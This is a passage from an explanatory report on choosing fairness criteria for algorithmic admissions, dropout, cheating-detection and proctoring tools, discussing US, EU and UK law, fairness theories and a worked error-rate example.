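The federal government still collects outcomes by race, but for a different test. A new survey, the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS), requires colleges to report the test scores, grades and family incomes of applicants, admitted students and enrolled students by race and sex (Garcia, 2026, *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges*). The Justice Department also receives data from dozens of universities every quarter. The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026) reports that the department has opened more than 100 investigations and is considering using AI to analyse what it receives.

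Such data let investigators check whether applicants with equal scores had an equal chance of admission. Unlike demographic parity, this criterion allows a large gap in overall admission rates between groups. It also differs from calibration because it doesn't depend on how students did after enrolling.

Comparing the average scores of each group's admitted students is a common shortcut, but it can wrongly suggest that the groups faced different standards. Suppose a university admits everyone who scores 0.7 or above. In group A, 400 of the admitted students score 0.9 and 200 score 0.7, while in group B, 50 score 0.9 and 150 score 0.7. The average is 0.83 for A's admitted students and 0.75 for B's. An investigator might conclude from these averages that B's applicants faced a lower standard, although everyone faced the same one. She has to compare applicants with the same score, or look closely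 at those near the threshold.

Even a careful comparison depends on which scores she has. If applicants from B with a given test score tend to have better recommendation letters, a race-blind process will admit them at a higher rate than other applicants with that score. The survey collects numbers, so a college that fears an investigation may give more weight to numbers and less to letters, which are harder to quantify and defend.

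The data are unreliable so far. Fewer than one in five institutions had everything that ACTS required, and about two-thirds needed at least the 200 hours that the department had predicted (Alonso, 2026, *Vast Majority of Institutions Found ACTS Data Collection Burdensome*). These figures come from *Learning from the Initial ACTS Reporting* (Keller, 2026), which includes a survey of nearly 600 staff who compile such data. Some colleges have also resisted. In November 2026, a federal judge dismissed the government's suit for Harvard's admissions records on procedural grounds, but the government may refile it (Quinn, 2026, *DOJ, ED Demand for Harvard Admissions Info Dismissed—for Now*).

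### State laws

States can still prohibit unintended discrimination. In 2003, two years after *Sandoval*, Illinois passed a law that bars state and local government from using methods with a discriminatory effect and lets people sue. Its wording closely follows that of the federal regulation, which no longer exists.

Colorado went further in 2024 with a law written for AI, which covered decisions about enrolment and educational opportunities. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment, but excluded the use of AI to widen an applicant pool for diversity. The law required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but set no metric for it. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and kept revising it, so the 2024 text shows what a state could require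 but may not match what Colorado's colleges must do now.

The federal government has also tried to discourage such laws. EducationCounsel's *ALERT* (2025) lists an executive order of 11 December 2025 that targets state laws on AI. The order names Colorado's law as one that might force AI models to produce false results. This objection has some merit if a law requires equal scores for groups with different base rates, because an accurate model would violate it. But a duty of reasonable care doesn't require equal scores, and a college could meet it by checking error rates or by changing what it does with a prediction. An executive order also can't repeal a state's law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

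### The EU asks for a bias check but sets no limit

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses in education, which ranges from admissions to detecting cheating, has gaps. The entry on cheating refers to behaviour "during tests", so it plainly covers proctoring software but may not cover a detector that a lecturer runs on coursework.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. It doesn't define bias statistically or set a limit on how much is acceptable. A provider could comply by comparing selection rates, error rates or calibration across groups, and would prefer whichever measure made its product look best.

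Article 15 of the Act requires the instructions for use to state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics behind it, but Article 13 requires performance figures for specific groups only "when appropriate". A university will therefore get an overall accuracy figure, but may have to argue for the figures it needs to compare groups. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in such details, and a provider that follows the official ones is presumed to comply. These bodies could end up choosing the metric, and few students or teachers will have a say in their decisions.

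These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states negotiated a postponement in 2026. The obligations now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

Older discrimination law applies in the meantime. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers education and still contains the kind of rule that the US government repealed. It prohibits neutral-looking practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. Under the same body of law, Robin Pocornie presented enough evidence that her university had to justify its proctoring software.

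### Britain's two duties

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies, including England's publicly funded universities and Ofqual, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. "Equality of opportunity" here has its everyday meaning, not the statistical one. Public bodies must consider these needs properly, but the duty doesn't require any particular result.

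The duty can still be demanding for a body that buys software. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* that a police force had breached it when trying out facial recognition. The force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex, and the manufacturer wouldn't reveal its training data. The court accepted that the company might have commercial reasons for secrecy, but held that the police still had to meet their duty. A British university that relied entirely on a proctoring vendor's assurances would be in a similar position. Like the EU, the court did not define unacceptable bias.

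Ofqual's other duty is much more specific. The Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009 gives it the objective of securing qualifications that reliably indicate what students know and can do, and represent a consistent level of attainment, including over time. This objective amounts to near-calibration across schools and years, which Ofqual aimed for in 2020.

When the two duties conflict, the specific one has an advantage. Officials can test compliance with it by comparing this year's results with last year's, whereas they can show due regard, which the other duty requires, by writing a careful equality analysis. The education secretary's instruction about grade profiles that year also favoured the specific duty. Ofqual did not check equal opportunity across schools, and neither duty required it to.

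### Which groups anyone can compare

A university can compare groups only if it knows who belongs to them. In an OECD chapter on algorithmic bias, Baker, Hawn and Lee describe this comparison as two steps, getting data on students' identities and then seeing how the model performs for each group. They warn that privacy rules increasingly block the first step, and that institutions find it hard to collect such data later. They also cite a survey of research that used demographic data to make predictions. About half of those studies never used that data to check whether the model worked equally well for different groups.

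The available data also determine which unfairness people notice. Baker and colleagues found that most studies look at race, nationality and sex, largely because researchers have data on them. ACTS reinforces this focus in the United States. A college that has spent hundreds of hours assembling records by race and sex can reuse them for an audit, but it may have nothing comparable on first language or disability, which matter more for detectors and proctoring. The EU AI Act makes a useful exception by letting providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they strictly need it to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

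### Defaults in software and contracts

Developers tend to compare groups on the metrics they already use to measure performance, which settles the criterion without any discussion of fairness. For a dropout model, "precision" is the share of flagged students who would drop out, so comparing it across groups tests predictive parity. "Recall" is the share of future dropouts the model flags, so comparing it tests equal opportunity, with dropping out as the predicted outcome. If a developer reports only one of these comparisons, the college won't see whether groups differ on the other.

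Auditing toolkits have defaults too. Aequitas compares groups on many measures, but by default it counts a group as fairly treated if its rate is between 80% and 125% of the reference group's. The 80% figure matches the one in the 1978 employment guidelines, but it makes little sense as a general standard for false accusations. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of one group's honest essays and 4% of another's, the ratio is exactly 80%, so the detector passes. At a university with 20,000 honest essays from each group, the first group would still receive 200 more false flags than the second.

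The screens that staff use rarely show how the software's error rates compare across groups of students. An instructor with one class can't tell from her students' suspicion levels whether the software makes more mistakes about Black students, because she teaches only a few Black students and doesn't know who cheated.

Contracts matter most when they set a target for accuracy. Suppose a college's contract requires a model to be correct for at least 88% of students. If 90% of the students belong to one group and the model is correct for 92% of that group, it can be correct for only 65% of the other students and still meet the requirement, with an overall accuracy of 89%.

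An accuracy target also sets the threshold. Accuracy counts every error equally, so the best threshold for course placement is a 50% chance of passing the college-level class. This treats failing that class as exactly as harmful as taking an unnecessary remedial one. The two may be equally harmful, but the college should decide that, and an accuracy target in the contract gives the vendor a reason to decide it first.

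Buyers often don't ask vendors which fairness criterion a product meets. The Student Defense report recommends that college leaders ask what problem an AI product solves, whether it creates value for students, whether the college has the policies to manage its risks and whether the college is being transparent. According to Sanchez, the report treats bias as one of the main risks, but none of these questions would make a vendor reveal its error rates by group. Certification could help, but only if the buyer knows which comparison the certificate covers. Baker and colleagues mention one scheme, run by the nonprofit Digital Promise, for products designed with racial equity in mind.

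### Does calibration win by default?

One explanation for calibration's popularity is that it needs no special rule for any group. A university can rank everyone by one score and apply one threshold, whereas the rival criteria usually need different thresholds for different groups. The evidence partly supports this explanation, since US law now forbids setting different thresholds by race, the testing *Standards* favour equal prediction, and a university can check predictive parity with its own records.

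The law protects the use of a single rule for all racial groups, but a single rule doesn't guarantee calibration within each group. Suppose a race-blind model scores 100 applicants from each of two racial groups at 0.6, and 50 of those in A and 70 of those in B would succeed. The score is right on average, so the model looks calibrated until someone checks the groups separately. With a threshold of 0.65, the university rejects all 200, including the applicants from B, who have a 70% chance of succeeding. The direct correction is to raise B's scores to 0.7 and lower A's to 0.5, but that is a group-specific rule, which a US university can't use. It would have to find other evidence that explains the difference, such as which courses each school offers, and use it for everyone.

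American college admissions default to a single race-blind threshold, whether or not the scores are calibrated within each group. Federal civil rights rules no longer give colleges much reason to check calibration. A college that does check may hesitate to act on the results, because the Trump administration has threatened to punish schools for any consideration of race in their policies, as Ma (2026) describes in *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools*.

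Calibration has less influence on tools that flag students for cheating. Vendors of AI-text detectors advertise low false positive rates, and proctoring scores often aren't presented as probabilities. But an advertised false positive rate is usually an average over everyone, so it doesn't guarantee equal error rates across groups.

Some governments have written a kind of parity into policy. Brazil's 2012 quota law reserves half the places at federal universities for students from public schools. Within that half, it reserves places for Black, brown and Indigenous students at least in proportion to their share of the state's population. Demographic parity differs slightly because it compares admission rates among applicants. If a group makes up 40% of residents but only 25% of applicants, and it gets 40% of the places, its applicants are admitted at twice the rate of everyone else.

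England has targets instead of quotas. In 2018, the Office for Students, which regulates universities there, set a target for 2038–39 of eliminating the gap in entry to the most selective universities between young people from the neighbourhoods that send the most and the fewest students to higher education. Universities that charge the higher level of fees must agree plans for widening access. If a university agrees such a plan and then buys an admissions model tuned only for accuracy, it has adopted two criteria that may conflict, and nobody may notice the conflict until the university has allocated its places.

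## How should an institution choose a criterion?

When the law lets an institution choose a criterion, the institution still needs a reason for its choice. Some researchers recommend weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each criterion, while others start from a theory of what equal opportunity requires. The institution could also ask the people affected, or decide not to automate the decision.

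### Weighing the consequences

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) argues that an institution should decide which outcomes it wants and then look for the policy that best achieves them, much as Petersen and Novick urged in 1976. A university would list its goals, such as more graduates and a more diverse class, find out which combinations are possible, and defend its choice openly. Software that enforces a fairness criterion can hide this choice, because nobody sees the better policies that the criterion ruled out.

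In an earlier version of "The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness", Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) recommended, as a simple starting point, estimating risk as accurately as possible and treating people with similar risks alike, whatever their group. They allowed exceptions where a decision also affects other people. For example, a diverse class may benefit every student, which could justify different standards for different groups.

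Someone who holds this view can still object to a calibrated score. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants, so it estimates risk from ZIP codes alone. If Black and white residents of each ZIP code default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can reject creditworthy Black applicants because they live in high-risk areas. A university that judged applicants only by their schools could likewise reject strong students from weak schools.

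People disagree about how to value outcomes. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, point out that adding up everyone's well-being can't distinguish an equal result from a very unequal one with the same total. They conclude that choosing how to value outcomes is a political act. Adding up benefits also gives innocent students weak protection. If a cheating detector deters 50 students from cheating but gets one honest student punished, the total might favour using it.

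A defender can reply that every threshold implies some view of how bad each kind of error is, so a college that refuses to state its view still relies on one. The college can also treat a false accusation as far worse than a missed cheat. If it considers one 99 times as bad, it should accuse a student only when the chance that she cheated is above 99%. A safer approach is to set a limit on false accusations first and weigh harms and benefits only within that limit.

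### Theories of equal opportunity

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, connect fairness criteria to political philosophy. They compare what a person actually gets, a, with what she should get based only on things she can fairly be held responsible for, d. The difference is the advantage or disadvantage that the system gives her:

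u = a − d

In the simplest version, a system is fair if people with the same d have the same chances of each value of u, whatever their sex, race or family background. Different assumptions about what people deserve then yield the familiar fairness criteria.

| Criterion | Assumption about what people deserve |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone deserves the same |
| Equal error rates | People with the same true outcome deserve the same |
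| Predictive parity | People with the same prediction deserve the same |

Heidari and colleagues give a case where the last assumption makes sense. Students in an online course must pass an oral exam, and anyone who fails has to wait a year to try again. Software uses their study habits to predict whether they are ready. The prediction brings no benefit in itself, but a student who wrongly expects to pass may lose a year. Among students predicted to pass, the chance of passing should therefore be the same for every race.

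The framework is most useful for ruling criteria out. Demographic parity makes little sense for accusations of cheating, because honest students and cheats don't deserve the same treatment. Equal error rates are doubtful for admissions if many poor students drop out because they run out of money, since the true outcome then reflects something they aren't responsible for.

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) distinguishes formal equality of opportunity, where the best-qualified person wins, from substantive equality, where people also get a fair chance to become qualified. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, anyone may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. This competition meets the formal standard but not the substantive one.

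They think admissions should lean toward the substantive version, because a university place is itself a chance to build qualifications. Following the economist John Roemer, they suggest ranking applicants against others in similar circumstances and admitting the best from each group. A percent plan does this by grouping applicants by school.

Arif Khan and colleagues acknowledge that Roemer's method doesn't show how to compare the best applicant in one group with the best in another. In the earlier admissions example, taking the top 40% of each group would satisfy demographic parity but produce 100 fewer graduates than a single threshold. The theory doesn't settle whether parity is worth that loss. Heidari and colleagues also leave it to stakeholders and experts to decide what people are responsible for, which leaves much of the original disagreement in place. But staff and students don't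 need to know any statistics to argue about whether someone is to blame for running out of money.

Even a well-chosen criterion can fail to serve its purpose. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) warns that satisfying a fairness metric doesn't always distribute benefits as intended, because metrics simplify the moral ideas behind them. An exam board could equalize false negative rates by failing more students who deserve to pass in the group with the lower rate, which would help nobody. Heidari and colleagues mention a principle that avoids this by allowing an inequality if it makes the worst-off group better off.

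### What people judge fair

The people affected by the errors have a strong claim to help decide which errors are more acceptable. Surveys give some evidence of what they might choose, but little of it comes from education.

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to imagine software that detects cancer in patients of two races. Participants were recruited through university mailing lists, graduate housing and data science groups. The 28 questions varied how accurate a separate model was for each race and how much training data each race had. In one example, the separate models were 88% accurate for race A and 78% accurate for race B. Participants rated the fairness of three combined models, with accuracies of 88% for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for A and 78% for B.

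Participants preferred equal results when the separate models were equally accurate or when they didn't know the models' accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to consider it fairer to keep the difference. Taken literally, this means they would consider a model that is 88% accurate for race A and 78% for race B fairer than one that is 88% accurate for both, even though the second would be better for race B without making it worse for race A. Perhaps participants doubted that such a model was possible. The paper's abstract and introduction seem inconsistent about whether a shortage of data for one race made the gap more or less acceptable.

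*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports two online experiments about loans, in which people tended to prefer "calibrated fairness" to two other definitions. Here, the term means dividing money in proportion to how likely applicants are to repay, which is different from calibrating a score. A university can't divide a place this way. The closest equivalent would be a lottery in which better applicants had better odds, and people who like the principle for loans might dislike it for admissions. The experiments also found some support for affirmative action.

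The 2021 review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* reports that people find algorithms more problematic in some fields than in others, so views about cancer or loans may not apply to exams. In one experiment it describes, people thought using a characteristic was fairest when it made predictions more accurate. By that standard, a dropout model shouldn't use students' race if including it barely improves the predictions.

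Self-interest also affects the answers. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment designed to separate self-interest from concern about bias. Researchers told online workers that an algorithm had either passed or failed them on a qualification test. Some workers saw similar error rates for all groups, while others saw unequal rates, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Tong and colleagues cite research in which people rated algorithms as fairer when the decisions favoured them.

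People may also endorse a principle without seeing what it requires. Mehrabi, Huang and Morstatter (2020) propose in *Statistical Equity* that decisions should compensate for past ones until the groups' combined rates are equal, and they had people compare this with demographic parity. Suppose the university in the admissions example admitted 60% of group A and 20% of group B last year. To compensate fully this year, it would have to admit 20% of A and 60% of B. It would then reject 400 of A's 600 high scorers, and the number of graduates would fall from 640 to 440. Some people who like the idea of compensation would surely object to this result.

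None of these studies asked applicants, students or teachers to choose a criterion for an educational decision they were facing. The nearest evidence is Ofqual's 2020 consultation, in which a narrow majority supported giving statistics priority over teachers' grades. Months later, the public rejected the resulting grades. Even organisations that want to know what people think may not know how to find out. Participants in a design project for the lending platform Kiva struggled to explain how they would measure perceptions of fairness (*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, 2026).

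A college that lets students vote on a criterion would learn more by showing them how many people in each group would be admitted, rejected or accused under each option. But a vote couldn't settle what the college owes a small minority. If faulty software puts 40 of 2,000 students at risk, those students have only 2% of the votes. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose rules as if they didn't know their own place in society, and a college could ask students to do the same. The college should also set a limit on wrongful accusations, and no majority should be able to remove that limit.

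### Deciding not to automate

Card and Smith argue that anyone who weighs consequences must also consider not using an automated system. They would include the wider effects of replacing many human decision-makers with a single policy, since one faulty model can reject the same student everywhere it is used.

People may be no fairer than software. At St George's, the program copied the staff's prejudices, and it was easier to prove discrimination by the program than by a committee. This is a good argument for software when somebody has to make the decision anyway, as in admissions. It is a weaker argument for using software to accuse students of using a language model, because a college doesn't have to guess who used one if it can ask students to write under supervision.

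### One choice, worked through

Suppose a college with 2,000 students wants to use proctoring software for exams taken at home. The smallest group it plans to check is its 40 students with registered disabilities.

The first step is to identify the decision and who each kind of error harms. Here, a flagged student goes to a misconduct review. A false positive puts an honest student through a time-consuming and distressing review, and she may lose her grade. A false negative lets a cheat keep a grade she didn't earn, which slightly harms everyone else by making grades less trustworthy.

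The college should also name the groups before it sees any results, so it can't select flattering comparisons. Kizilcec and Lee note that the right groups depend on the tool, and cite studies that compared urban with rural students and fast learners with slow ones. For proctoring, skin tone and disability are obvious choices.

Next, the college has to check whether it can trust the recorded outcome. Its past misconduct verdicts are unreliable because the reviewers saw the software's flags, so it runs a mock exam in which nobody has a reason to cheat.

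The primary criterion is equal false positive rates, because the main danger is that the software will flag honest students. The college also asks some volunteers to cheat, as in the Twente experiment, and measures how many the software catches.

The college then needs to decide the highest rate of false flags it will accept, which is easier to judge as a number of people. If students sit five exams a year and each exam carries a 2% risk of a false flag, almost 10 in every 100 students will be falsely flagged at least once a year (1 − 0.98⁵), assuming the errors are independent. The college decides to accept no more than 2% per exam for any group. This is a value judgement, and another college could reasonably choose a lower limit.

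In the mock exam, the software flags 10 of 1,000 students without disabilities. Their false positive rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) from 0.5% to 1.8%. That is within the limit. For the 40 students with disabilities, the interval is very wide however many of them the software flags.

| Students flagged out of 40 | False positive rate | 95% interval |
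|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.1% to 13% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.6% to 17% |
| 4 | 10% | 2.8% to 24% |

If the software flags two of them, a standard test won't find a significant difference from the other students' 1%, although the true rate could be as high as 17%. Even a perfect result can't show that the software meets the 2% limit. With n students and no flags, the upper end of the interval is

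1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The upper end falls below 2% only when n is at least 183. Testing the same 40 students five times wouldn't solve the problem, because software that misreads a student's tics once will probably misread them every time. But if five similar colleges combined their results and found no false flags among 200 students, the upper end would be 1.8%.

A college that can't get such data has to decide who bears the risk of error. Since the software is used to accuse students, the college should treat it as unproven for this group and not use it on them. It could offer a supervised exam on campus to anyone who prefers one, so that students don't have to disclose a disability to avoid the software.

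Finally, the college has to provide a way to correct mistakes, but relying on students to appeal can create a new inequality. Suppose the software wrongly flags 20 students in each of two groups, and every appeal succeeds. If 90% of the flagged students in one group appeal and 50% in the other, the college will wrongly punish two students in the first group and ten in the second. The college should review every flag before acting on it. The reviewer should watch the recording before seeing the suspicion score, and the student should be able to see the evidence and respond.

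### The same steps for other decisions

The procedure leads to different criteria when a decision brings a benefit or when places are limited.

| Decision | Error to control first | Primary criterion | Second check | Remedy for a student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce place | Rejecting a capable applicant | Calibration within each group | Equal opportunity | Second reading before places are full |
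| Offer of help | Missing a struggling student | Equal false negative rates | Whether the help works for each group | Asking for help without a flag |
| Certificate | Too low a grade | Individual fairness | False negative rates by group and school | Re-marking or an exam |
| Accusation | Flagging an honest student | Low and equal false positive rates | Share of cheats caught | Review of every flag |

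When a college has a limited number of places, admitting one applicant means rejecting another, so applicants can reasonably expect the same score to mean the same chance of success. If the college also finds signs of a gap in equal opportunity, it should look for better evidence about the group the gap disadvantages, especially in the United States, where it can't set different thresholds by race.

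A college can set a looser tolerance when it is offering help, and small groups are less of a problem. If it can't tell whether a model misses too many students in a group of 40, it can offer tutoring to all of them. It should then check who benefits. Kizilcec and Lee distinguish equality, where every group gains the same amount, from equity, where the group that started behind gains more. They report that most studies of educational technology found that advantaged students gained more.

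For a certificate, students should be compared by their work, so two equally good exam scripts should get the same grade. Giving one student the grade she earned doesn't take a grade from anyone else, so a college has little excuse for leaving a known error uncorrected.

### Changing the decision itself

All the criteria apply to a fixed number of places and a fixed body of evidence, but an institution can sometimes change both. Suppose the university in the admissions example expands from 800 to 1,000 places and fills the new ones at random from the applicants who scored 0.3. The share of capable applicants it admits rises from 80% to 83% in group A and from 40% to 50% in group B. The gap narrows from 40 percentage points to 33, and nobody loses a place. The university gets 60 more graduates, but 140 of the new students don't finish, so it would also need to support them and keep their debts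 low.

Lotteries are another option when applicants are nearly equal. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a law firm that shortlists everyone with the necessary training and then draws lots for interviews. A university could draw lots among applicants near its admission threshold. Suppose 300 applicants for the last 100 places have scores spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.74. Choosing the top 100 by score would produce only about 1.3 more graduates than a lottery, even if the scores were perfectly accurate. If differences that small are mostly noise, the lottery would produce almost as many graduates. It would also reduce the selective labels problem.

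Card and Smith accept that lotteries can be fair when everyone deserves an equal chance, and that they make a system harder to manipulate. They are more sceptical about using lotteries as experiments, because experiments can hurt people, for instance by giving loans to borrowers who can't repay. A university can limit this risk by entering only applicants it would be willing to admit. It should publish the range of scores and let outsiders watch the draw. A lottery would be wrong for a certificate or an accusation, because those should depend on what the student did.

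An institution can also replace a prediction with direct evidence, such as a supervised exam. Students in England in 2020 wanted a chance to show what they could do, and no adjustment to the grading model could have given them one. Supervised exams require rooms, staff and accommodations, and they can disadvantage anxious students or those with poor schooling. But they let a student show that a model's prediction about her would have been wrong. For the college with 40 disabled students, supervising their exams may well cost less than gathering enough data to show that the software is safe for them.
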